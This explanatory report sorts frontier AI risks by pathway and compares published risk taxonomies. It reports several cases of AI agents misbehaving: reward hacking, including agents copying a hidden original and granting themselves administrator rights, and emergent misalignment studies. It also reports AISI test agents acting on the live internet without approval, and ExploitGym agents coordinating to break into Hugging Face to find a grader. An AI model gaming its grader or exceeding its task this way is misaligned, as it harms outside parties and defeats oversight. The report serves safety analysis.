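# Risks from frontier AI models by pathway: system behaviour, individuals, states and companies

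## What a risk pathway is

A risk pathway is the route from a model's capability to a harm, identified by whose choice or behaviour drives it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given time. General-purpose means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing a program to answering a question about chemistry. The abilities that make such models useful can also do damage. In one pathway, the model does something nobody asked for. In two others, a criminal or a government uses it to do harm. In a fourth, a company sells it for an ordinary purpose and the product works, but people end up worse off.

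The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer, often the developer itself, is the organisation that puts the model into a product or process. A hospital that builds a frontier model into its booking system is a deployer, for example. The user is whoever gives the model its instructions. Outsiders may check the developer's work, and an outsider with continuing, employee-like access is called an embedded evaluator. Many models run only on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model privately.

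Users increasingly give AI models goals instead of questions. An agent is a model set up to use tools and take many actions in sequence towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds to its definition that agents work "with little to no human oversight". An agent may already have acted by the time anyone checks, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

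### Capability, harm and safeguard

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and how well it can do it, under given conditions. A harm is a loss or injury that someone suffers, such as an emptied bank account. A safeguard is any technical, legal or institutional measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

A risk pathway is an account of how a model's capability leads to a harmful event. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a capability as a hazard, which in safety engineering means a potential source of harm, because the same biological knowledge serves medical research and weapons work. Some further event has to occur before anyone is hurt. Developers' safety policies nonetheless tend to use capability as a stand-in for risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology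 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that these policies set thresholds for what a model can do but don't measure the risk itself.

For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues turn that account into arithmetic:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, 200 thieves each try five break-ins a year, one attempt in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the loss rises to $4 million. Researchers use the term uplift for how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools already available. Here, uplift is the change in the chance of success, and the extra attempts are a separate effect. If a check then prevents half the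 thieves from opening an account, and they stop stealing altogether, the loss falls to $2 million even though the model is as capable as before.

The formula suits theft better than it suits other harms. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no pre-AI baseline for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside effective human direction and regaining that direction is very hard or impossible. They also do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

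### Three questions that separate the pathways

Did anyone intend the harm? If so, who was that? And who had the power to prevent it? The answers give four pathways.

| Pathway | Did anyone intend the harm? | Who was that? | Who had the power to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable system behaviour | No: the model did something that neither its developer nor its user wanted | Nobody | The developer, through training and testing; whoever set the model running, through the access they gave it |
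| Misuse by individuals and small groups | Yes | A person or group acting for no government | The developer and deployer, by refusing service; the police; the owner of the target |
| Use by states | Yes | A government agency or its contractor | That state's legislators and courts; other governments; the developer, so far as it can turn a government away |
| Ordinary company deployment | No: the product worked as designed | Nobody | The company, in choosing what to sell, to whom and how fast; regulators |

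"Anyone" here means a person or an organisation. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer and user did not intend, therefore belongs to system behaviour, however purposeful the model looks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a misaligned model as an adversary in its own right. That may be the right view for an engineer building defences, but nobody can fine or imprison a model, so law and persuasion have to work on the people who train and run it.

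Intending a harm means aiming at it. A company that sells a product knowing it will hurt some people is not aiming at the injury, so the case stays with company deployment, though the company may be much more to blame than one that had no idea. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, makes the same distinction, with one branch for creators who anticipate harm and another for creators who intend it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks, defines intent more loosely, counting an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Under that definition, a foreseen side effect of a profitable product could count as intentional.

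States raise a different difficulty. An intelligence agency that reads a foreign ministry's mail will call it defence, and may have a reasonable argument. The question about intent is only whether the agency meant to do what it did to the people affected, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the act was defensive.

In two of the pathways, nobody intends the harm, and the same company could often have prevented either kind. We can distinguish them by asking whether the harm would still have happened if the model had done exactly what its developer and user wanted. If not, the harm came from the system's behaviour; otherwise, it came from the decision to deploy the model.

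The individuals pathway includes criminal and terrorist groups of any size, as well as companies that set out to defraud their customers with a model. These are all cases of misuse, the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. The state pathway follows the test in Critch and Russell and covers actors who work on behalf of a government body. It includes an engineer's work writing intrusion tools under contract to a ministry, but not crimes the same engineer commits for personal gain.

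An actor's pathway doesn't depend on its skill. Murray and colleagues borrow a scale from the research institute RAND that ranks hacking operations in five steps, from those of hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A rich criminal gang could well outrank a poor country's spies on this scale, but it still belongs with the individuals because the police can arrest its members, while the spies' own country's law usually protects them.

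Intent is useful for classifying misuse but much less so for other risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper behind the MIT database, compares how published sources assign responsibility for each kind of risk. The sources consistently present misuse as human and intentional, but for many other risks they show no such agreement about who is responsible or whether anyone intended the harm. That is a good reason to ask about prevention as well. The resulting four headings are nearly the same as four of the five that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used in a January 2026 essay, judging by Quartz's account.

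### One capability, four pathways

Suppose a developer trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and it can find one in a file-transfer program that thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries use. This example is invented, but each part of it now has at least a rough real counterpart.

A bank sets the model up as an agent and tells it to test the bank's own network. The network withstands the test. The agent, still working towards its goal, uses the flaw to break into a supplier connected to the bank, which nobody had named. There is no criminal to arrest, and a check on the account would have found a respectable bank with a lawful purpose. The people to persuade are the developer, who can train the model to stay within its task, and the bank's engineers, who decided what the agent could reach.

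The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered something close to this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without the testers' approval. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' misuse filters were off in those runs, so the 8 per cent rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

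Now suppose a thief rents the same model and uses it to find the same flaw and copy a hospital's patient records to hold them to ransom. Training the model to stay within its task doesn't help here, because the thief has made the theft its task. The developer can train the model to refuse, check who is opening accounts and watch for abuse, and the police can go after the thief. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't check accounts or watch for abuse, and the refusals are easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups are already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

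An intelligence agency uses the flaw to read a foreign ministry's mail. The agency pays its bills, passes any identity check, and may be acting lawfully under its own country's rules. Measures that would block a thief are therefore unlikely to stop it. Restraining it falls to the legislators and judges who set its limits, the managers at the developer who sign the contract, and the governments it spies on.

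Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to around 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. At the same time, the American military was arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model. By June, Semafor was relaying reports that the agency was using it for hacking, but these reports were unconfirmed.

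Finally, the developer sells the model to anyone who will pay, and tens of thousands of honest firms use it to find and report flaws in the software they depend on. The handful of volunteers who maintain the file-transfer program receive more reports in a week than they can deal with in a year. Some hospitals shut systems down rather than run them with known flaws, and cancel operations. No customer did anything wrong, and refusing any single buyer would not have prevented the harm. The seller could have released the model more slowly or paid for repairs, and a regulator could have required it to.

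The real figures come from a far more cautious release, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update on the programme, reports that by late May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company explains the low number of patches by saying that many reports were recent and that it was probably missing some patches, but it also describes a security system that was overloaded before Mythos arrived.

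A test of the model's skill at finding flaws would produce the same score in all four cases, so the score would not help anyone decide whether to talk to the bank's engineers, the police, a parliament or the sales department.

### The argument for sorting by pathway

Set out in steps, the case for this way of dividing the risks is short.

1. Safeguards act on particular actors.
2. Actors differ in motive, resources and exposure to law.
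3. So the pathway, which identifies the actor, should guide the choice of safeguard.

Shah and colleagues group risks on much the same grounds, because measures against a hostile human differ significantly from measures against a hostile AI. Chin likewise pairs intentional harms with checks on customers' identity, and unintentional harms with accountability and failure analysis. Both groupings meet Critch and Russell's standard that a classification should reveal new risks or point to useful interventions. They note that one could sort AI risks perfectly by whether the day of the month is a prime number, but would learn nothing from doing so.

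The main alternative to sorting risks by pathway is to sort them by what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes developers' safety frameworks as converging on domains such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sorting by capability helps a developer decide when a model needs safeguards, but it is less useful for deciding whom those safeguards should constrain.

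The premise that actors differ seems sound, since a government can change the laws that a thief has to hide from. The premise that safeguards act on particular actors is the one most open to doubt. In the best-known objection, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that talk of misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step in a long causal chain. Its example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Anyone who classified the crash only as system behaviour would have spent money on better cameras and missed the reasons the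 brake was off.

Asking who had the power to prevent a harm recovers some of this, because it leads from the car to the engineers and then to their managers. The question stops helping when many firms compete and each would lose by slowing down alone. This kind of harm is a structural risk, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single one at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. The pathway can then show where to start looking for a safeguard, but it gives little indication of how far the search should go.

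Some safeguards also work regardless of who or what is behind an attack. The maintainer who refused the agent's code in the AISI incident would presumably have refused it from a human attacker too. A patch for the file-transfer program would keep out the bank's wayward agent, the thief and the intelligence agency. The volunteers who would have to write that patch are the same ones overwhelmed with reports because of the developer's sales.

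## How published classifications divide the risks

Almost everyone who has classified the risks of AI starts with whether someone intended the harm. Some researchers then consider who intended it, others whether the model knew what it was doing, and others what pressures made the harm likely. These choices affect planning. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, sorted the risks into four categories and then planned for only two of them.

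### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, writers on AI policy usually divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe an accident as a system behaving in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They describe misuse as people using AI unethically, with malicious use as only the clearest case. That definition covers thieves and secret police, and perhaps also a company that knowingly sells a harmful product. Later authors mostly narrowed misuse to deliberate harm.

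Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a category for structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. A technology can change these for the worse even when it works and nobody abuses it. They give the example of the railways in 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen the war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

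The AI counterpart concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and missiles much easier to track, a government that feared losing them might strike first in a crisis. The fighting need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. Incentives also shape technology, as when competitive pressure led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake.

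### Six types sorted by accountability

In 2023, Critch and Russell published a decision tree that classifies AI risks by accountability. It covers only society-wide harm. The user answers five questions in order and stops at the first "no".

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
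2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

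The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. Each question has two possible answers, so every harm falls into one of the types. Type 1 covers cases with no single creator whose intentions anyone could ask about. A real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

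Critch and Russell mostly rely on invented stories for Types 2 to 4. In a Type 2 story, a chatbot advises stressed young adults to get some distance from whatever is troubling them. The advice is harmless in trials, but then more than half of people in their twenties start using the chatbot, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs and courses together. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant learns from its users' approval. It gets more approval when it makes them nervous about the person they are writing to, and over several years much of the population becomes anxious and easily offended. In the Type 4 example, a company keeps running a profitable system after its own staff have warned that it may be hurting people.

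The chatbot worked as designed, so its harm belongs under ordinary company deployment. The email assistant learned something its maker did not want, so its harm belongs under system behaviour. Critch and Russell sort by what the creators expected, which may not separate the two cases, because a creator can be equally surprised by harm from either kind of model.

A bigger difficulty is that all the questions are about creators. They suit a weapon that someone builds for a purpose, but not a thief who rents a general-purpose model to rob a hospital. The company that created the model expected it to have a major impact and has published warnings about its dangers, but does not want anyone hurt. Those answers lead to Type 4, wilful indifference, and leave the thief out of the classification. Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponization is broader than their decision tree, since it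 includes somebody who converts a delivery drone to carry explosives. Counting anyone who modifies or directs a system as one of its creators would include the thief, but the model would then have two creators with different intentions, and the robbery would fall under two types.

### Causes inside companies and inside models

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published the same year, sorts risks by source into four categories. Malicious use is intentional harm by individuals or groups. An AI race is competition that pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that build it. Rogue AIs are systems that people can't control, for instance because they pursue a flawed objective to extremes or seek power.

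The main new heading was organizational risk. In the 2019 division, an accident was something a system did, but Hendrycks and colleagues look at the people around the system, using Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as comparisons. A developer might leak a model by accident, let someone steal it, underfund safety research or silence worried employees. Because the paper is about catastrophes, it gives less attention to ordinary commercial harm, which appears mainly as mass unemployment and dependence on AI resulting from the AI race.

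Shah and colleagues divided accidents differently in 2025, according to what the model knew. They use four headings:

- Misuse: the user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations or systems interact to cause harm, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

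In the sense used here, a model "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, because the bias is inside it. A model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has only made a mistake, provided nobody had told it where the user was. The distinction is useful because an engineer could in principle find misalignment by examining the model alone, but would need to know about the model's surroundings to find a mistake.

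Shah and colleagues set aside two of their four areas, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, and they think structural risks usually need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. They also warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

### What the MIT database counts

The first version of *The AI risk repository*, released in August 2024 by an MIT-led team, collected 777 risks from 43 published classifications. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74. The team sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was caused intentionally, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each criterion has a third option for risks that are mixed or unclear.

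The team found enough detail to sort 1,480 of the risks in this way. The source documents attribute 42 per cent of these to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, while 21 per cent are mixed or unclear (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 per cent. Some 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it.

These figures are shares of entries in other people's lists, so the 42 per cent for AI systems does not measure how much of the danger they cause. A risk that appears in many lists counts many times, and the team recorded neither likelihood nor severity. In the first version, as MIT Sloan reported, the shares were 51 per cent for AI and 34 per cent for humans. The change reflects the documents and perhaps how the team sorted them, not how AI systems behave. The team has not yet tested whether independent readers would sort the same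 risks in the same way.

Anyone who relies on a single classification is likely to miss risks that others include. *The AI risk repository* divides risks into 24 kinds of harm. The average source it reviews covers only eight, and the most thorough covers 20. Only 7 per cent of the sources include risks from AI systems interacting with each other, although agents are now in wide use.

### Three lists for policymakers

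The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 divides risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal activity and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit. Their omission of a topic therefore does not imply that they consider it harmless.

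The month before, the head of Anthropic had published his own list. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, names five risks:

- Autonomy: AI systems develop dangerous aims or behaviour of their own.
- Misuse for destruction: individuals or small groups gain the means to kill or sabotage on a large scale.
- Misuse for seizing power: a government, or possibly a company, uses AI to dominate others.
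- Economic disruption: AI takes part peacefully in the economy but puts many people out of work or concentrates wealth.
- Indirect effects: rapid progress destabilises society in ways that are hard to foresee.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a list of dangerous abilities. It specifies four systemic risks that developers who sign it must assess for their most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. In EU law, "systemic" refers to large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is not how Bengio and colleagues use the word. A terrorist attack by one person could count as a systemic risk under the Code, while Bengio and colleagues would call it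 malicious use.

### The categories side by side

The table places each scheme's categories under the four pathways. A category appears in multiple columns if its contents fall under more than one pathway. The entries for the MIT database are its seven broad domains of harm, with two narrower topics in the last column.

| Scheme | System behaviour | Individuals and small groups | States | Company deployment | Fits nowhere |
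|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accident | Misuse | Misuse | Structure, in part (monopolies, job losses) | Structure, in part (nuclear instability) |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Type 3, in part | Type 5, criminal weaponization | Type 6, state weaponization | Types 2 and 4; Type 3, in part | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Rogue AIs | Malicious use | Malicious use; AI race, in part (military) | AI race, in part (corporate) | Organizational risks |
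| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misalignment; mistakes | Misuse | Misuse, if the developer objects | Structural risks, in part (companion chatbots) | Structural risks, in part (gradual loss of control) |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Loss of control | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | None of the four | Nothing |
| Amodei, 2026 | Autonomy | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power | Economic disruption | Indirect effects |
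| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malfunctions | Malicious use | Malicious use | Systemic risks | Nothing |
| *The AI risk repository*, 2026 | System safety and failures; discrimination and toxicity; misinformation; privacy and security | Malicious actors | Malicious actors | Human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm | Risks from interacting AI systems; AI welfare |

Most entries in the last column involve many actors, none of whom could have prevented the harm alone. Organizational risks are there for a different reason. A leaked model harms nobody until someone uses it or it acts on its own, so a leak is a failure of a safeguard on one of the other pathways. AI welfare concerns harm to AI systems rather than to people.

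A company that used its own model to seize power is also hard to classify. Amodei groups it with governments that do the same. Classifying by intent would put it with individuals and small groups, as it would a firm that sets out to defraud its customers, but a large developer is an odd fit for that category.

The column for company deployment is the least settled. None of the EU Code's four named risks arises simply from selling a product that works, although developers who sign the Code must also look for other systemic risks. Other classifications tend to group commercial harm with very different problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for instance, put monopolies under the same heading as nuclear instability.

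### Why criminals and governments share a heading

Five of the eight schemes group a lone criminal with a government agency under misuse, malicious use or malicious actors, and the EU Code does not separate them either. The simplest explanation is that these schemes sort risks by intent or by type of harm, and both can be the same for a criminal and an agency. Many are also written with the developer's defences in mind, and a developer will want the same defences whoever the attacker is.

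A single heading has the advantage that a developer can respond to an attack before finding out who is behind it, which may be unclear at first. It also means nobody has to decide how to classify hackers whom a government sometimes pays and sometimes only tolerates. Bengio and colleagues report that both malicious actors and "state-associated groups" use AI tools in cyber operations, and a developer can act on that without knowing how close the association is.

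Putting individuals and governments in the same category makes it harder to choose remedies, because what works against one may not work against the other. Shah and colleagues explain that severe deliberate harm is rare because norms, laws, police forces, armies and intelligence services make it difficult to commit and unattractive to attempt, but a government controls several of those institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. All three would help against a cult that wants a biological weapon. But their malicious use heading also includes censorship and mass surveillance, and the three measures would do little about a government that trains its own model and writes its own liability law.

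Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse leaves a further gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. An intelligence agency that uses a model under a contract with the developer isn't misusing it by this definition, even if it harms the people it spies on. Their paper classes surveillance and the entrenchment of dictatorships as structural risks, which it sets aside. The agency's abuses would come under malicious use in Hendrycks and colleagues, and under malicious actors in the MIT database. The database separately lists, under socioeconomic harms, the power gained by those who control the agency.

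Critch and Russell avoided this in 2023 by asking whether the creators were state actors, but most later schemes did not follow them. Amodei has since brought back a division, but based it on what people want and how powerful they already are. He argues that ability and motive seldom go together among small actors. People trained to make a biological weapon rarely want to make one, but a model could supply the training that people who do want one usually lack. A powerful government can already hire experts, but a model may free it from needing other people's cooperation, since automation, as Shah and colleagues point out, makes a bad actor less dependent on human help.

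This affects what a test of a model can show. Measuring how much a model helps a novice is informative about small actors, but much less so about a government that already employs experts. Critch and Russell's question about legal status seems more useful for choosing safeguards, though, because Amodei's heading for terrorists would also include a small, poor government that wanted to cause destruction.

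### The dispute over "structural risk"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat structure as a way of looking at any risk. They compare it to asking why a slope became so steep rather than what set off the avalanche. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, defends this reading. According to the post, accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural. The useful questions are how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

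Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, made structural risk a category for harms that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. The Uber crash had structural causes on the 2019 reading, but it does not look structural on their 2025 test, since one engineer could have left the brake on. Someone might reply that a colleague under the same competitive pressure would then have switched it off. The verdict depends on how much of the surrounding pressure is held constant when imagining the change, which the test does not settle.

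Other authors use the idea more narrowly. Hendrycks and colleagues apply "environmental/structural" to the AI race, so it mainly means competition. Critch and Russell's diffusion of responsibility overlaps substantially but depends on whether anyone in particular created the technology. Their leading example, the flash crash, fits poorly with the 2025 definition, which also requires a structural cause to develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract it. The crash took minutes, although the trading systems behind it took years to build.

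Some readers of *Clarifications* objected to the word "structural" and also doubted that accident and misuse can be separated. The author conceded in reply that harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, but argued that sorting harms by which of these was "mostly" to blame would be confusing, because it is unclear what "mostly" means. One comment proposes using the law's scale instead, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale would help to grade one company's blame for a foreseeable injury, but it would help little with the flash crash, where there was no single company to grade.

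The 2019 reading is more convincing when the aim is to understand why something went wrong, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the Uber crash was "really" an accident. A company writing a safety plan still needs categories, because it has to say which risks it will deal with. But it may label as "structural" any risk it would rather leave to others. Shah and colleagues list AI companions that draw people away from real relationships as an example of structural risk. One company alone may not be responsible for the overall trend, but each company that sells such a companion can change its own product without waiting for a new institution.

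## Unpredictable system behaviour

A model's behaviour can be unpredictable in at least three senses, and a safeguard against one can be useless against the others.

Some behaviour is erratic because models normally pick each word partly by chance. The same model can get a sum right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and an early mistake in a long task can spoil all the work that follows.

Other behaviour is consistent but directed at the wrong goal, which is called misalignment. A coding agent that has learned to pass tests by tampering with them will probably do so again on the next hard task. This behaviour stops being surprising once someone works out what goal the agent is pursuing.

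People can also misjudge what a model is able to do. AISI let its test agents onto the open internet because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An unexpected ability may do no harm by itself, but it can make an existing fault much more serious. For example, an agent that tends to cheat at hacking tests is only a nuisance until it hacks well enough to endanger people outside the test.

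### Random and systematic failure

Statisticians have a way to separate erratic errors from consistent ones. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts at the same task. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from each other. When the right answer is fixed, the two add up:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose two agents pay a firm's invoices, and each gets one in ten wrong. Agent A fails at random, with a 10 per cent chance of error on any invoice. Agent B gets every foreign invoice wrong, which is a tenth of the total, and the rest right. Each failure scores 1 and each success scores 0.

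Agent A averages 0.1 on every invoice, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Agent B always scores 1 on foreign invoices and 0 on the others, so its variance is 0 on both, and its squared bias across all invoices is 0.1. Squared bias and variance add up to 0.1 for each agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, one attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Squared bias | 0.01 | 0.10 |
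| Variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Failures, majority of three attempts | 2.8% | 10% |
| Failures, majority of five attempts | 0.9% | 10% |

With three attempts and a majority vote, Agent A fails only if at least two attempts go wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Voting doesn't help Agent B, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. Someone has to notice the pattern and either retrain Agent B or give the foreign invoices to a person.

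Even for Agent A, repetition helps only if the attempts are independent and the agent does nothing irreversible before the vote. If it sends the money on the first attempt, the next two don't help. Agent B's fault is easier to catch in testing, because a single foreign invoice exposes it, while testers could easily miss a random fault that appears once in a million attempts.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models the same tasks repeatedly to measure how much of their error was systematic and how much was variance between attempts. The longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and in several experiments they were less so. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of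 a wrong goal. This offers some reassurance about the risk of models scheming, but the study's measure is the share of error that is systematic, not the amount. Systematic errors could make up a smaller share of a model's errors and still be common enough to matter, particularly if thousands of copies make the same one at once.

### How training produces behaviour nobody specified

Developers shape a frontier model's behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and adjust them until the network predicts text well. At this stage it can continue a scientific paper or a scam letter. Developers then train it on examples of helpful answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts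 the parameters to favour whatever produced high scores.

The grader can score only the part of the model's behaviour that it has access to. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives an example in its technical report on the July 2026 attack described below. During training, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It found a way to access the hidden original and copied it. The grader compared the copy with the original, found a perfect match and rewarded it, which made similar behaviour more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

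Most of the cheating OpenAI found was more mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI also notes that an agent should sometimes find a shortcut, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

Broken tasks make the problem worse. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent explored the machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded this too. Reporting that the task was impossible would presumably have earned no reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but can't catch them all at this scale. Its later review found that this kind of unauthorised probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the July attack.

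Training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The broad misbehaviour did not appear in a control experiment where the code was just as flawed but the user had asked for it for a security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, as well as the habit of writing it.

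Training on insecure code is artificial, whereas *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used real training tasks, although the model was first taught ways to cheat on them. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users in tests and to sabotage code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely removed the wider misbehaviour, even though the cheating continued. This fits the explanation that the effect of training depends on what an act implies about the model as well as on the act itself.

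### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each instructed to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

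The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had been given accidentally impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not yield the string. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the strings without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and in their written reasoning they assumed that a grader would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have submitted the calculated strings and received full marks.

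This was systematic failure on a large scale. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it, so a vote among them would have approved it. METR reports that they did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's figures also show the conditions that led to this failure. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that longer runs should fail in more varied ways. That may have happened here, but longer runs also gave agents more time to find each other.

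Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to the contents of the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

Their access had limits that matter for what anyone can conclude:

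- They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down.
- OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to the conclusions.
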